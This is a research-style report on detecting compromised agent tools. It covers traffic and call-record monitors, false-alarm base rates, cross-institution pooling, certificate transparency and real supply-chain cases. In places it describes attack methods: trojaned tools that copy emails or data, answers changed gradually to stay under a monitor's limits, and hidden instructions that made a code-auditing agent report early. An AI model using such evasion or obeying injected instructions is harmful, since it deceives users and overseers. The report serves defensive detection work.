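An F1 score can be badly misleading when nearly every case is malicious. Safe-NID flagged every tool, which makes it useless as a detector. But because 95% of the tools were trojaned, it had a precision of 0.95 and a detection rate of 1, which give an F1 of 0.974, higher than that of GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5. Yuan and colleagues therefore also report balanced accuracy, the average of the share of trojaned tools flagged and the share of clean tools passed. Safe-NID's balanced accuracy is 0.5, the same as guessing, and ShieldNet's is 0.987.

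No scanner or judge of inputs and outputs had an F1 above 0.051, because the compromises in the benchmark don't change those inputs or outputs. These detectors may do better against other kinds of compromise.

The four leading models that read traffic wrongly flagged between 26.5% and 34.4% of uncompromised tools. Computers on a local network routinely ask which machine holds a given address, and most of the errors came from mistaking these requests for an attacker's search. The models also missed compromised tools. GPT-4.1, for example, classified a compromised tool's get_current_time call as benign because the user had only asked for the time. ShieldNet did better because its training included traffic from uncompromised tools.

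When each run is scored separately, ShieldNet has an F1 of 0.995 and wrongly flags 0.8% of uncompromised runs, compared with about 13% for GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.

ShieldNet did almost as well on 17 categories of server that were absent from its training data, wrongly flagging 2.6% of the uncompromised tools. It also detected three attacks that were not in that data, with F1 scores of 0.949 to 0.982. These scores are more informative than the main one because fewer than half of the cases in this test were malicious. But each new attack closely resembled some in the training data. For example, one hid data with a standard encoding, and the training data included attacks that used non-standard encodings. An attack unlike any in the training data might be harder to detect.

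### One malicious call in 10,000

Nobody knows what share of real tool calls is malicious, but it is surely far below 95%. If it is one in 10,000, ShieldNet's false-positive rate of 0.8% means about 80 false alarms for each true one. Its F1 would then be about 0.02, compared with 0.995 on the benchmark.

An institution whose local tools handled 100,000 calls a day would get 800 false alarms daily. Investigating them at ten minutes each would take about seventeen full-time employees.

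For half of the alarms to be correct, the false-positive rate would have to fall to about 0.01%. Showing that the rate is that low requires a very large number of uncompromised runs. One of Yuan and colleagues' tests used 2,603, and even if the detector had raised no false alarms, the test would have shown with 95% confidence only that the rate was below about 0.12%.

Security researchers have known about this problem since at least 2000, when the computer scientist Stefan Axelsson described it in a paper on detecting network break-ins. Erbacher (2022), in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity*, argues that the field still lacks a clear idea of how low a false alarm rate has to be.

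The low base rate of attacks can also surprise people who build detectors. *Living-off-the-Land Abuse Detection Using Natural Language Processing and Supervised Learning* (2022) describes models trained to recognise malicious commands. The researchers found far more false positives than they had expected, and later traced the excess to the low base rate. They advise against simply making the detector stricter, because it would then miss more real attacks, and prefer to have human analysts sort through the extra alarms.

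### Reducing the number of false alarms

An institution can investigate each flagged tool once instead of each flagged call. ShieldNet's false alarms came from 22 sound tools, many of which exchange data with outside web services, for example to post to social networks or fetch market prices. An institution with 200 sound tools might expect to investigate about four of them. Once it has confirmed that a tool's connections are legitimate, it can ignore later alarms about those connections. It should still investigate other alarms from that tool, because an attacker might later take it over.

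This estimate holds only if the same tools keep causing the false alarms. If each run of an uncompromised tool had an independent 0.8% chance of causing a false alarm, more than half of these tools would have caused at least one after 100 runs each.

In that case, the institution could wait for a second alarm. The chance that two particular runs of a sound tool would both set off an alarm is 0.8% × 0.8%, or 0.0064%. A trojaned tool from the benchmark acts on every call, so it would almost certainly set off both. In practice, the gain would be smaller, because false alarms cluster on certain tools. The rule would also miss a tool that stole everything the attacker wanted in a single call.

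Raising alarms sooner leads to more false positives. ShieldNet can examine traffic while a tool is running by checking the latest 100 events after every 50 new ones. On average, it raised the alarm 5.8 seconds after the attack had finished, and it flagged 2.9% of benign runs. When it checked only the latest 30 events, the average delay fell to 0.4 seconds, but the false-positive rate rose to 16.5%. With either setting, the average alarm came too late to stop the attack, though it could still prevent the next one.

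### Limits on where a tool may connect

A tool that reports the time has no reason to contact a network device. If the institution blocks such connections, it doesn't need a detector to decide whether they are malicious. *AgentBound* (2025) describes such a system for MCP servers. Each server declares the permissions it needs, such as reading files or using the network, and the system blocks everything else. Yuan and colleagues also suggest listing the outside services that each server may contact, because ShieldNet's false alarms came largely from tools with many legitimate connections.

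But somebody has to write a correct list for every server and update it when the server changes. A tool that searches the web may need to contact almost any address, so a list would hardly restrict it.

An attacker can also send data to a permitted address. *From Tool Connection to Execution Control* (2026) tested permissions for individual tool calls and found that these permissions can't stop sensitive content from being sent to an approved destination as an ordinary argument. For example, an email tool that secretly adds a recipient can send the extra copy through the same email service as the original message, so a list of permitted addresses would allow both.

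### What a call record contains

Monitoring a tool's traffic requires control of the machine the tool runs on, but an institution can keep call records for any tool, including a hosted one. A call record lists the tools an agent called, the order of the calls, the arguments the agent passed, and the results the tools returned.

Institutions have to set up their own logging of tool calls, because the MCP specification recommends it but doesn't require it (Narayan, Jyoti and Singh, 2026, *ChainWatch*). A common solution is a gateway, a program that all calls pass through and that stores a copy of each.

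Call records can reveal a compromised tool when the compromise changes what the agent does next. In Microsoft's invoice scenario, for example, only the sequence of calls was suspicious. Call records don't reveal the trojan in get_current_time, because the agent's request and the tool's answer are both normal.

Narayan and colleagues propose detecting such sequences by assigning each call to one of six stages of an attack, from exploring the available tools to sending data out. For instance, the system would raise an alarm if an agent read sensitive data and soon after passed it to a tool that uses the network. The design has no measured results, but other researchers have built and tested detectors that use call records.

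### Rules learned from normal runs

*TraceAegis* (Liu, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) derives rules from the gateway logs of an agent's normal runs. One of its two test agents helps patients find the right hospital department. The agent looks up the symptoms the system recognises, calls a tool that recommends departments, and fetches a checklist from each department.

TraceAegis first works out the usual order of the tools, which is symptoms, then recommendations, then checklists. A patient with ankle pain and anxiety needs checklists from both orthopaedics and psychiatry, but in the logs the agent may fetch them in either order. TraceAegis therefore treats the two departments as alternatives at the same level and splits each run into shorter paths, each leading to one department.

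For each path, an AI model then writes a rule summarising the circumstances in which the agent takes it. For example, if the logs contain patients with knee pain and arm pain who went to orthopaedics, the rule links both symptoms to that department. To check a new run, TraceAegis first tests whether the run follows a known order. If it does, an AI model judges whether the run's content satisfies the rule.

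The researchers tested this on the hospital agent and on one that handles a company's purchase requests. They created 1,300 normal and 300 abnormal runs for each. In half of the abnormal runs, the agent made a malicious or unfamiliar sequence of calls. In the other half, the sequence was familiar but the content was wrong; for example, the agent sent a patient with back pain to psychiatry.

TraceAegis detected 93% to 97% of the abnormal runs with the best two of the five AI models tested. The reported precision and accuracy imply that it also flagged about 3% to 8% of the normal runs. The rules helped most when the sequence was familiar. For purchase requests of this kind, the model GPT-OSS-120B found 13 of 150 abnormal runs on its own and 130 with TraceAegis.

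Liu and colleagues also tried TraceAegis on an agent that a technology company uses to find security flaws in software. The company's testers attacked the agent, for example by hiding instructions in a configuration file so that the agent wrote its report before it had finished checking the code. TraceAegis detected 132 of 140 altered sequences. The researchers don't report how many normal runs it flagged in this test.

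Each agent needs its own rules, and the researchers tested TraceAegis only on agents whose normal runs it had already analysed. It is designed to flag any sequence missing from the logs, so a harmless new feature would set off alarms until someone updated the rules. As with any baseline, if a tool was already compromised when the institution collected the logs, the rules would treat its behaviour as normal. New data can add to the learned relations between tools but can't remove any.

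### Content and metadata

In *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic* (May 2026), Zavrak asked which parts of a call record are useful for detection. The study used a public collection of 605 normal sessions and 3,797 attacked ones, covering 80 tasks such as managing files and calendars. The attackers had altered the arguments the agent sent, the answers it received, or both.

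The detectors received either metadata or content. The metadata were the names of the tools, the length of each answer and a short code computed from the arguments. The content was the text of the arguments and answers, converted into lists of numbers that represent its meaning. Some detectors also used the order of the calls and any data that one call passed to another.

Zavrak measured how often a detector scored a randomly chosen attacked session higher than a randomly chosen normal one. Guessing would give 50%. A detector given metadata reached 64%, and the same type of detector given content reached 92%. XGBoost, a standard method based on decision trees, did best at 97.5%. It received the content but no information about the order of the calls. It detected 92.7% of attacked sessions and wrongly flagged 7.1% of normal ones, the lowest false-positive rate in the study for these data.

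If one session in 10,000 were attacked, these rates would produce about 770 false alarms for each true one. The detector also works only after a session has ended, so it is better suited to an audit than to stopping a payment.

Researchers commonly split sessions at random into training and test sets, but sessions from the same task then appear in both, which can overstate how well a detector performs on new tasks. When Zavrak split sessions this way, a detector that used metadata scored 90%, compared with 64% when the two sets contained different tasks. It had learned which tools were typical of which tasks, and that knowledge didn't help with new tasks. The score of the same type of detector using content rose from 89% to 99%. Zavrak therefore used separate tasks for training and testing in the main results.

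Even those results may be too high. The attacked sessions all came from one AI model, while the normal ones came from eight, so a detector could have learned to recognise that model's writing style. On a second collection, with 2,084 different tools and shorter sessions, the best detector scored 78% on the same measure. It found 61% of the attacked sessions and flagged 21% of the normal ones, even though it had trained on other sessions from the same collection.

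Detection also depended on the kind of attack. In one breakdown of the main data, a detector found 82% of the attacks that altered only the tool's answers but 37% of those that altered only the arguments. An altered argument can be hard to detect because replacing one file name with another changes the text very little, and both names may be plausible.

A detector also needs enough examples of normal work. In *Temporal Attack Pattern Detection in Multi-Agent AI Workflows*, Del Rosario (2026) trained a language model on about 80,000 examples, an estimated 90% of which concerned attacks. In a small test, the model flagged 9 of 15 malicious call records as malicious, but also 10 of 15 harmless ones. It labeled the other 11 records "suspicious" and none harmless. For example, it mistakenly identified data theft when an agent queried a database, created a report and emailed it.

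The call record probably wouldn't help detect the attack on check_payee, because the agent makes the same calls in the same order as it does for an honest payee.

### Damage that produces no traffic

A trojaned tool can do harm without using the network, for instance by deleting files or altering a local database. Yuan and colleagues excluded such actions from their benchmark, and ShieldNet can't detect them.

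The operating system can record a tool's network traffic and calls. *Kernel-Layer Runtime Defense for LLM Agents Against Indirect Prompt Injection* (2026) uses eBPF, a Linux feature that runs small monitoring programs inside the kernel, the core of the operating system, where a compromised tool can't easily switch them off.

However, *Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM)* (2026) warns that the kernel's records show basic operations, such as opening a file or writing to it, but not their purpose. If a file-management tool deletes a folder, the record is the same whether the user or the attacker asked for it. To tell the difference, the institution has to match the kernel's records with the call records and the user's request.

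### Delayed and conditional triggers

Every trojaned tool in Yuan and colleagues' benchmark acts each time the agent calls it. They left delayed triggers, conditional triggers and slow attacks to future work. ShieldNet, like an online watchdog, would be running when a tool with a delayed or conditional trigger finally misbehaved, but it might have only one short burst of traffic to analyze. Nobody has measured how well it would detect the attack in that case.

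Research on other malicious software suggests that triggers are uncommon but effective. *How Effective Are NPM Malicious Package Detectors?* (2026) examined 6,420 malicious packages from npm, the main public registry for JavaScript code. In 80.3% of them, the attacker made no attempt to avoid detection. When a package checked its surroundings before acting, detectors found it 39.5% of the time on average.

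*Do Not Mention This to the User* (2026) studied agent skills, packages of instructions and code that extend what an agent can do. The researchers ran suspicious skills for up to 60 seconds in an isolated environment, planted fake passwords and recorded the network traffic. They could not confirm malicious behaviour in 4,130 of the skills. Some of these may be harmless, and others may act maliciously only on a certain date or in a production system.

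The best evidence on delayed attacks through MCP comes from Rostamzadeh and colleagues, whose monitor checks a tool's answers rather than its traffic. Before the attack begins, the monitor learns how many records the tool normally returns, which fields they contain and how much the numbers vary. This baseline is clean if the attacker waits, but an attacker who acts immediately may corrupt it. The monitor wrongly flagged 7.7% of legitimate answers.

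The monitor's success depended on how much the attack changed the form of the answers. When a server reversed the meaning of an answer, the monitor cut the attack's success rate from 87.9% to 38.3%. When the server returned genuine data about the wrong company or place, the rate fell only from 90.6% to 74.0%, because nothing in the answer looked unusual. An attacker could also change the answers so gradually that no single step exceeded the monitor's limits.

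### Hosted tools

ShieldNet can't detect the hidden actions of a hosted tool, because they happen on the operator's machines. Suppose the attacker who took over check_payee also copied the details of every payee. The copies would leave from the checking company's servers, and a bank using ShieldNet would see the same traffic as before.

The checking company could monitor its own servers, where the copies would appear as connections to an unfamiliar address. Its customers would depend on the company to notice the connections and tell them. If the owner of the service is the attacker, they have no reason to do either.

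## What can many institutions detect together that one cannot?

The fifty banks that use check_payee can't see inside the service, but together they receive 100,000 of its answers a day. Pooling these answers gives them a larger sample, which makes a small change visible sooner. It also lets them compare one bank's answers with the other banks', which can reveal a change that affects only that bank.

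### A larger sample

Before the attack, each bank averages 44 flagged payees a day, and chance typically moves that number up or down by six or seven. After the attack, the average is 40, so one day's count at one bank provides almost no evidence of the attack.

Suppose a bank wants a test that looks only for a fall, has a 0.1% chance of a false alarm when nothing has changed, and has a 90% chance of detecting the real change. If the bank knows the normal rate exactly, the number of calls it needs is

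n = [z_α × √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + z_β × √(p₁(1 − p₁))]² ÷ (p₀ − p₁)²,

where p₀ is the normal share of flagged payees and p₁ is the share after the compromise. The values z_α = 3.09 and z_β = 1.28 come from the normal distribution and correspond to the 0.1% and the 90%. With p₀ = 2.2% and p₁ = 2.0%,

n = (3.09 × 0.1467 + 1.28 × 0.14)² ÷ 0.002² ≈ 100,000.

One bank needs 50 days to make that many calls. By then the attacker has got 200 bad payees past that bank and 10,000 past all fifty. Together, the banks make 100,000 calls in one day, and 200 bad payees get through in that time. Because the formula divides by the square of the difference, a change half as large takes about four times as many calls to detect.

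The formula assumes that the counts vary only by chance, but the share of bad payees also rises and falls with fraud campaigns, holidays and paydays. Suppose that share typically varies by 5% of its usual value from one day to the next, at all banks at once. One bank then needs 56 days instead of 50, but the pool needs seven days instead of one. The shared variation is small compared with the chance variation in one bank's counts, but large compared with that in the pool's. Adding more banks hardly helps, because even an unlimited number would need six days. A slow trend is worse, because waiting longer doesn't average it out.

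Variation specific to each bank averages out across the pool. The more of their variation institutions share, therefore, the less they gain by pooling. Nobody appears to have published figures on how much is shared for agents' tools.

### When the attacker targets one bank

Suppose the service gives false clearances to only one of the fifty banks. The pooled count falls from 2,200 flagged payees a day to 2,196. By the same formula, the banks would need about 257 million calls, or seven years of pooled data, to notice the drop. The targeted bank could notice it in 50 days by watching its own count.

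Comparing that bank with the other 49 keeps the change visible. If all fifty normally have the same rate, the comparison detects the change in about 51 days, hardly longer than a test against an exactly known baseline. It also removes variation common to all the banks. A holiday that raises the share of bad payees everywhere still leaves the targeted bank below the others, and a legitimate update to the service affects all fifty alike. Comparing every bank with the rest requires a stricter limit, because each of the fifty tests could raise a false alarm. Keeping the overall chance of a false alarm at 0.1% lengthens the wait to about 78 days.

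Banks can detect the attack much sooner by comparing the service's answers to the same query. Suppose a partner bank resubmits a random tenth of the targeted bank's clearances, or 196 a day, and a sound service would give both banks the same answer. Each of the four false clearances a day has a one-in-ten chance of being resubmitted, so the partner has a 92% chance (1 − 0.9²⁴) of finding at least one conflict within six days. One conflict is enough to start an investigation, whereas a lower count could always be due to chance.

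Comparing answers works only if the service lies to one bank and not the other. An attacker who expects the banks to compare answers can have the service clear the chosen accounts for every bank, but then every bank's records contain the false answers, and the fall in the pooled count is easier to detect.

### Stability Arena's divergence ratio

A public website already makes a comparison of this kind for hosted AI models. Leshin and colleagues built Stability Arena to publish the results of Stability Monitor, the service that regularly fingerprints a model's answers. Several companies often host the same model. For each company, the site measures the distance between its fingerprints and the pooled fingerprints of all the others over the same period. It then computes

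divergence ratio = this company's distance from the others ÷ the median of all the companies' distances.

Suppose five companies have distances of 0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 1.2 and 3.0. The median is 1.0, so the last company has a ratio of 3, meaning it differs from the rest three times as much as the typical company does. The site recalculates and plots the ratios every day, so a user can see when a company began to diverge.

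If all five companies adopted the same new version on the same day, the distances between them, and therefore the ratios, would barely change. Leshin and colleagues point out that the ratio is sensitive to individual outliers rather than to shifts that affect everyone. If the companies updated one after another, the ratios would show a series of spikes. Comparing each company with its own earlier baseline would also detect the simultaneous update, so the two methods complement each other.

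A ratio above 1 isn't in itself a reason for alarm, because about half of the companies always have one. With only two companies, both ratios are always 1, since each is compared with the other. The majority may also be wrong. When Gao and colleagues tested Llama endpoints, they avoided this problem by comparing every provider with the model that Meta had released, at a cost of less than a dollar per audit, but most tools have no published original to compare against.

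Stability Arena sends its own requests, so it would miss an attack that targeted another customer of the same company. To find a targeted bank, the banks would all have to send the same probes to one service and use the ratio to see which bank's answers differed from the others'.

### DigiNotar and the value of a second viewpoint

Web browsers faced a similar problem before agents did. A browser trusts a website's key if a certificate authority has signed a certificate for it. Browsers accept many authorities, and an intruder who controls one can create a valid certificate for almost any site.

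This happened to the Dutch certificate authority DigiNotar in 2011. The security company Fox-IT investigated, and its report *Black Tulip* (2012) dates the break-in to 17 June. The intruder reached the servers that managed certificates on 1 July and created the first false certificate on 10 July. DigiNotar discovered the problem on 19 July, when staff restored a broken automatic test and it found a mismatch between the certificates issued and the company's administrative records. DigiNotar cancelled the false certificates it knew about, and by the end of the month its employees believed they had contained the intrusion.

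They had missed a certificate for google.com. An attacker used it for weeks to pose as Google and intercept users' traffic. Browsers that received the certificate could check whether it was still valid through DigiNotar's status server, whose logs recorded such requests from 298,140 network addresses. About 95% of them were in Iran. DigiNotar held this evidence of the attack while it thought the incident was over.

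The warning came from outside DigiNotar, when a Gmail user asked on a Google support forum on 28 August why Chrome was blocking Google's site. Chrome ran an extra check on certificates for Google's own sites, so it rejected one that had passed the standard check. DigiNotar revoked the certificate the next day, after the Dutch government's response team contacted the company. A court declared DigiNotar bankrupt in September.

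Fox-IT identified 531 false certificates but could not be sure the list was complete. The intruder had tampered with the logs, which DigiNotar kept on servers the intruder controlled, so a clean log would have been no evidence that a server was uncompromised.

A user in Iran who saw only the false certificate had little reason to suspect it. A user in another country would have received a different certificate for the same site, and comparing the two would have exposed the attack. Wendlandt, Andersen and Perrig had proposed such a comparison in their 2008 paper *Perspectives*. In their system, computers called notaries connect to a website from several parts of the internet and record which key they receive. The user's software compares its own key with theirs. If the keys differ from place to place, that suggests an attack on one part of the network. The notaries' records over time also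 show whether a key has only just appeared.

Before issuing a certificate for a website, a certificate authority checks that the applicant controls the site, for example by asking them to publish a random number there. Since 15 March 2025, authorities whose certificates browsers trust have had to repeat this check from several locations or networks. An attacker who diverts internet traffic near the authority can make a check from one location succeed for somebody else's site. Google's *New security requirements adopted by HTTPS certificate industry* mentions one such attack that caused about $2 million in direct losses.

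Comparing answers from different locations exposes an attack only if the attacker can't control all of those answers. An attacker who diverts traffic in one country can't easily control the answers elsewhere, but one who has taken over check_payee can send the same false answer to every location.

### Certificate Transparency

Notaries have to contact a site while an attack is under way to detect it. *Certificate Transparency* (Laurie, Langley and Kasper, 2013) describes a system that instead records certificates in public logs, so anyone can inspect them later.

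A certificate authority submits each new certificate to a log, which returns a signed and dated promise to add it within a fixed time. The website presents the promise along with its certificate. Many browsers now reject certificates that lack such promises from at least two logs. A website's owner can search the logs for certificates they never ordered. An attacker with a false certificate for google.com must therefore either leave it out of the logs and have those browsers reject it, or include it and risk Google finding it.

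The log must show everyone the same list. To make this checkable, it computes a hash of each certificate, a short fingerprint that changes if the certificate does. It then combines the hashes in pairs until only one is left, called the root. For four certificates with hashes a, b, c and d,

root = H(H(a, b), H(c, d)),

where H is the function that computes a hash. To prove that the third certificate is in the log, the operator supplies d and H(a, b). The user computes c from the certificate, combines the three and checks that the result is the root. In a log of a million certificates, this takes only about 20 hashes. A similar proof shows that a newer root covers everything an older one did, so the operator can't quietly delete an entry.

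A dishonest operator could still keep two lists, one for users in a particular country and one for everyone else. Each list would have its own root and pass all its own checks. Users would discover this only by comparing their roots, which is easy because a root is a single short number. *Gossiping in CT* (Nordberg, Gillmor and Ritter, 2018) describes three ways to exchange this information, but the draft standard expired in July 2018. Requiring two logs makes the attack harder, because the operators of both would have to cooperate.

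A public record also helps only if someone reads it. From February 2024 to August 2025, the Croatian certificate authority Fina issued twelve certificates for 1.1.1.1, the address of a service run by the internet company Cloudflare, without Cloudflare's permission. Fina had recorded them in public logs, but Cloudflare learned of them only in September 2025, when outsiders reported them.

Cloudflare runs a log and sells monitoring. Its *Addressing the unauthorized issuance of multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1* (2025) gives three reasons why the company missed the certificates. Its monitor ignored certificates for numerical addresses, its filtering left too many alerts for staff to review, and because there were so many, it hadn't turned on alerts for all of its domains. Staff also misjudged two outside reports before a third reached the right team. Fina said it had issued the certificates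 for internal testing, and Cloudflare found no evidence that anyone had misused them.

### What a log of tools would need

*MCP-38* notes that MCP has no built-in signatures for tool definitions and no permanent public record of how they change. *Characterizing Network Centralization and Observability in the Remote MCP Ecosystem* (Sohail, 2026) proposes a public log to which operators would submit their tools' definitions whenever they deploy a server. A client would receive a hash of the definition when it logged in and could check that the log contained it.

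Sohail suggested the log after trying to inspect 179 remote servers. Of the 76 that responded, 63 required a login before showing their tools, so an outside researcher couldn't scan the tool definitions. Seven showed their tools openly, and a scanner found no hidden instructions in those definitions. A log would let outsiders read definitions without access to the servers. Sohail presents it as a direction for future work, and nobody has tested it.

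*Clawed and Dangerous* (2026) gives an example of a log entry, also untested, that lists the tool's name and version, its operations and their arguments, the permissions it requests, an expiry date and the publisher's signature. An entry for a local tool would also need hashes of every package the tool depends on, because the server on Corelight's workstation had run with 15 different sets of dependencies under one version number. An entry for a hosted tool would need to cover each version of the tool list that the operator shows to different customers. MCP clients would also have to refuse tools that weren't in the log, as browsers do with certificates.

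Checking such a log would be harder than checking a log of certificates. Google knows which certificates it ordered, so any other certificate for google.com is suspect. A tool's owner could also notice a version it never published, which would expose an attacker who had stolen its account. But if the owner is dishonest, or the attacker controls the owner's systems, customers have to judge whether a new description is harmful. The owner's signature doesn't help them, because it covers hidden code too, as *Signed, Sealed, Leaked* (2026) points out.

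An institution can also keep its own log. *Verifiable Manifest Signing and Transparency Enforcement for Secure MCP-Based LLM Pipelines* (2026) describes one that records each tool definition the institution has verified and accepted. The log uses the same tree of hashes, and an outsider can detect tampering only if somebody has saved earlier roots elsewhere. Institutions that exchanged entries could also find out whether one of them had received a different definition from the rest.

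None of these logs would reveal the false clearances from check_payee, because the tool's definition never changed. Detecting them would require the service to sign its answers. *SMCP* (2026), a proposed secure version of MCP, includes signed and dated records of each call and response. If the service signed both the question and the answer, two banks holding contradictory answers about the same account could prove to others that the service had given both.

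Payment checks are too private to publish, so a public log could hold only a hash of each signed answer, while the bank kept the answer. The log would prove that the answer existed when the hash was logged, without revealing it.

### Who already sees many institutions' calls

Several organisations can already observe a tool's behaviour at more than one institution.

| Organisation | What it sees | What it may miss | Why it may not report |
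|---|---|---|---|
| The company that hosts the tool | Every customer's calls | Which of its answers are false | Fear of losing customers; its owner may be the attacker |
| A company that runs a gateway | Its customers' calls to many tools | What happens on a tool's own servers | Contracts may forbid using one customer's records to warn another |
| A registry | New versions and addresses | Answers, and changes on hosted servers | Fear of wrongly accusing a publisher |
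| An AI company | Tool descriptions and answers that agents send to its models | Agents that use other models | Promises to keep customers' data private |
| An information-sharing centre | Members' reports | Compromises that no member has noticed | Members' conditions on what it may pass on |

AI companies may have the widest view. A company that hosts a model may see answers from the same tool at thousands of institutions, because the model receives the tool answers its agents use. The company could look for a tool description that differs at one customer, or for a sudden change in the form of a tool's answers. It would still have trouble recognising a false "no concerns", and many business customers pay for an assurance that nobody will analyse their data.

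DigiNotar shows how a company's interests can conflict with its customers'. It found false certificates on 19 July but did not immediately report the attack to customers or the authorities. *Operation Black Tulip*, a report by the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, criticises this failure. Browser makers could have stopped trusting the company weeks earlier if it had told them.

Banks exchange warnings through information-sharing centres such as the Financial Services Information Sharing and Analysis Center, founded in the United States in 1999. MITRE launched a similar scheme for AI in October 2024, in which organisations share anonymised reports of AI incidents. In its July 2025 AI Action Plan, the US government called for an information-sharing centre devoted to AI security.

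Such schemes mainly pass on incidents that a member has already noticed. This can shorten the time that other members are exposed, but it doesn't help them find a compromise that no single member can see. In the payee example, every bank could truthfully tell the centre that it had nothing to report. To find the attack, the centre would have to collect ordinary daily counts from all fifty banks.

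The evidence that combining institutions' records would work comes from certificates and hosted AI models. Nobody appears to have published a trial in which several institutions tried this for the same agent tool, so it is unknown how comparable their records would be or how quickly they could share them.

### Pooling without revealing customers

Banks can't freely show each other whom their customers pay. Sharing hashes of account numbers instead would let two banks find the accounts they have in common, but it wouldn't keep the other accounts secret. A fourteen-digit account number has only 10¹⁴ possible values, so a computer that hashed a billion a second would get through all of them in about 28 hours and could then reverse every hash. Adding a secret key to the hash stops outsiders from doing this, but not the participating banks that hold the key.

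The banks can detect the fall from 2.2% to 2.0% without sharing account numbers. Each bank only needs to share how many payees it checked and how many the service flagged. If these counts are also sensitive, the banks can use secure aggregation, which reveals the combined totals but not each bank's own counts.

Suppose three banks have 44, 39 and 47 flagged payees. Each pair agrees on a secret random number, which one bank adds to its count and the other subtracts. If the first and second banks choose 700, the first and third 200, and the second and third 500, they send:

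- first bank: 44 + 700 + 200 = 944
- second bank: 39 − 700 + 500 = −161
- third bank: 47 − 200 − 500 = −653

The random numbers cancel out, so the sum is 130, the true total. In practice, the banks would draw the random numbers from a much larger range so that the messages revealed nothing about the counts.

Even when secure aggregation hides the separate counts, each bank can subtract its own count from the total and compare itself with the other banks. A targeted bank could therefore discover that the service flagged 2.0% of its payees and 2.2% of everyone else's, without revealing this to anyone.

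The total can reveal private information. For instance, someone who knows every count but one can find the missing count by subtraction. Differential privacy limits this by adding random noise. A method is ε-differentially private if adding or removing one record changes the probability of any result by a factor of at most e^ε, so a smaller ε gives stronger protection. A standard way to do this for a count is to add noise with a typical size of √2 ÷ ε.

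The cost in detection depends on what the banks want to hide and who adds the noise. With ε = 0.1 and no day-to-day variation beyond chance:

| What the noise protects | Who adds it | Days to detect the fall |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (no noise) | Nobody | 1 |
| One payee check | A central party, once | 1.1 |
| One payee check | Each bank separately | 6 |
| A bank's whole daily count, up to 60 | A central party, once | About 345 |

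Protecting individual customers barely slows detection if the noise is added only once. The banks don't need a trusted central party, because each can add a small share of the noise before secure aggregation. But hiding a whole bank's count makes the pool detect a compromised tool more slowly than a single bank working alone.

### False reports

A pool also depends on accurate reports from its participants. If one bank overstated its count by 200 flagged payees a day, by mistake or because an attacker controlled its reporting, the pooled total would stay at 2,200 and hide the whole attack. Secure aggregation makes this harder to catch, because nobody could see that one bank had sent an implausible number.

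If the banks share their separate rates, they can use the median instead of the total, so that one false report hardly matters, however extreme it is. Detecting the same change with the median takes roughly 1.6 times as much data, so the fifty banks would wait almost two days instead of one. The median also misses an attack on fewer than half of the banks, which is another reason to compare each bank with the rest.

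An attacker might also join an open reporting scheme under many names and submit enough false reports to outnumber the honest ones. A banking centre can prevent this by admitting only licensed banks. Prevention would be harder in a public scheme for MCP tools, because many of the people who use and publish these tools have no licence or other status to check.

A participant could also falsely accuse a sound tool, perhaps to damage a competitor, so the others should be able to check accusations. If the complaint includes the exact request, another institution can send it again, though a tool that misbehaves only for the original caller will pass this test. If the service signed its answers, the signed answer would settle that case, because a participant couldn't forge the service's signature.

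### When every institution gets the same false answer

In the original attack on check_payee, the service clears the attacker's accounts for all fifty banks. If one bank rechecks an account that was cleared for another, it gets the same false answer. No bank stands out, and the banks' agreement is not evidence that the answers are true. Even together, the banks can detect the fall from 2.2% to 2.0% only by comparing current data with earlier data.

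Institutions that use different tools may also share a weakness. When Sohail measured a sample of servers in June 2025, 65 of the 76 that responded were on Cloudflare's network. Sohail warns that an incident there could disrupt or compromise connections to most of them at once. The true share may be lower, because 150 of the 179 addresses in the sample came from one hosting service, Smithery, and all the Smithery servers that responded ran on Smithery's own platform.

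The hardest compromise to detect is one that affects everyone before anyone has recorded a baseline. The banks would then regard 2.0% as normal, and comparisons over time or between banks would not reveal the compromise, however many banks took part.

The remaining evidence is whether the service's answers were right. Suppose each bank normally receives one fraud claim a day about a payee the service had cleared, and the attack raises this to two. One bank could attribute a bad week to chance, but the fifty banks together would see the total rise from 50 claims a day to 100. If the attack began before they started counting, 100 would look normal, but they could still compare their claims with those of banks that use another checking service. Those banks may have different customers and suffer a different amount of fraud, so only a large gap would be convincing. Claims may also arrive weeks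 after the payments.

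## How were compromised tools discovered in real cases?

The attack on check_payee is invented, but attackers have compromised several real tools that agents and their developers use. Companies and researchers published accounts of four recent cases, from August 2025 to November 2026. Two older cases, Codecov and XZ Utils, show how people noticed similar compromises in ordinary software.

### One added line in postmark-mcp

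Postmark is a service that sends email for other companies' software, and its owner maintains an official MCP server for it on GitHub. A developer copied the code and published it on npm as postmark-mcp. The security company Koi reports that the first fifteen releases worked properly, but the next one, version 1.0.16, added a single line that sent the developer a blind copy of every email. Koi discovered the compromise in September 2025.

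Koi's software, which examines new package releases, flagged version 1.0.16 of postmark-mcp because the tool's behaviour had changed. Koi's researchers then read the code and found the line responsible. They could read it because postmark-mcp was a local tool, whose code anyone could download.

The tool's answers gave users no sign of the change. The copies it sent to the developer's domain could be found in users' email logs, but nobody had a reason to search for them until Koi warned users and advised them to check.

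The developer didn't reply when Koi made contact, but deleted the package from npm. This prevented new installations, but copies that were already running kept sending emails to the developer until each user removed the tool. Koi reported the package to npm and published its findings. CERT.at's *Tageszusammenfassung* (2025), the daily bulletin of Austria's computer emergency response team, relayed the findings on 29 September. Koi doesn't date the releases, so it's unclear how long users were exposed.

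The number of users is also uncertain. Koi estimated that there were about 300 organisations by assuming that a fifth of one week's 1,500 downloads were in active use, but one organisation can download a package many times.

### Trivy and LiteLLM

LiteLLM is a Python library that gives programs one interface to AI models from many companies, and many agent frameworks depend on it. In March 2026, attackers gained access to LiteLLM through Trivy, a security scanner that developers run on their software before release.

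On 19 March, the attackers used stolen credentials to publish a malicious version of Trivy. Datadog's *LiteLLM and Telnyx compromised on PyPI* (2026) reports that they also redirected 76 of the 77 version labels on an add-on that runs Trivy during automated builds to their own code. A project that requested the same version as the week before received the attackers' code, which searched the build machine for passwords and keys.

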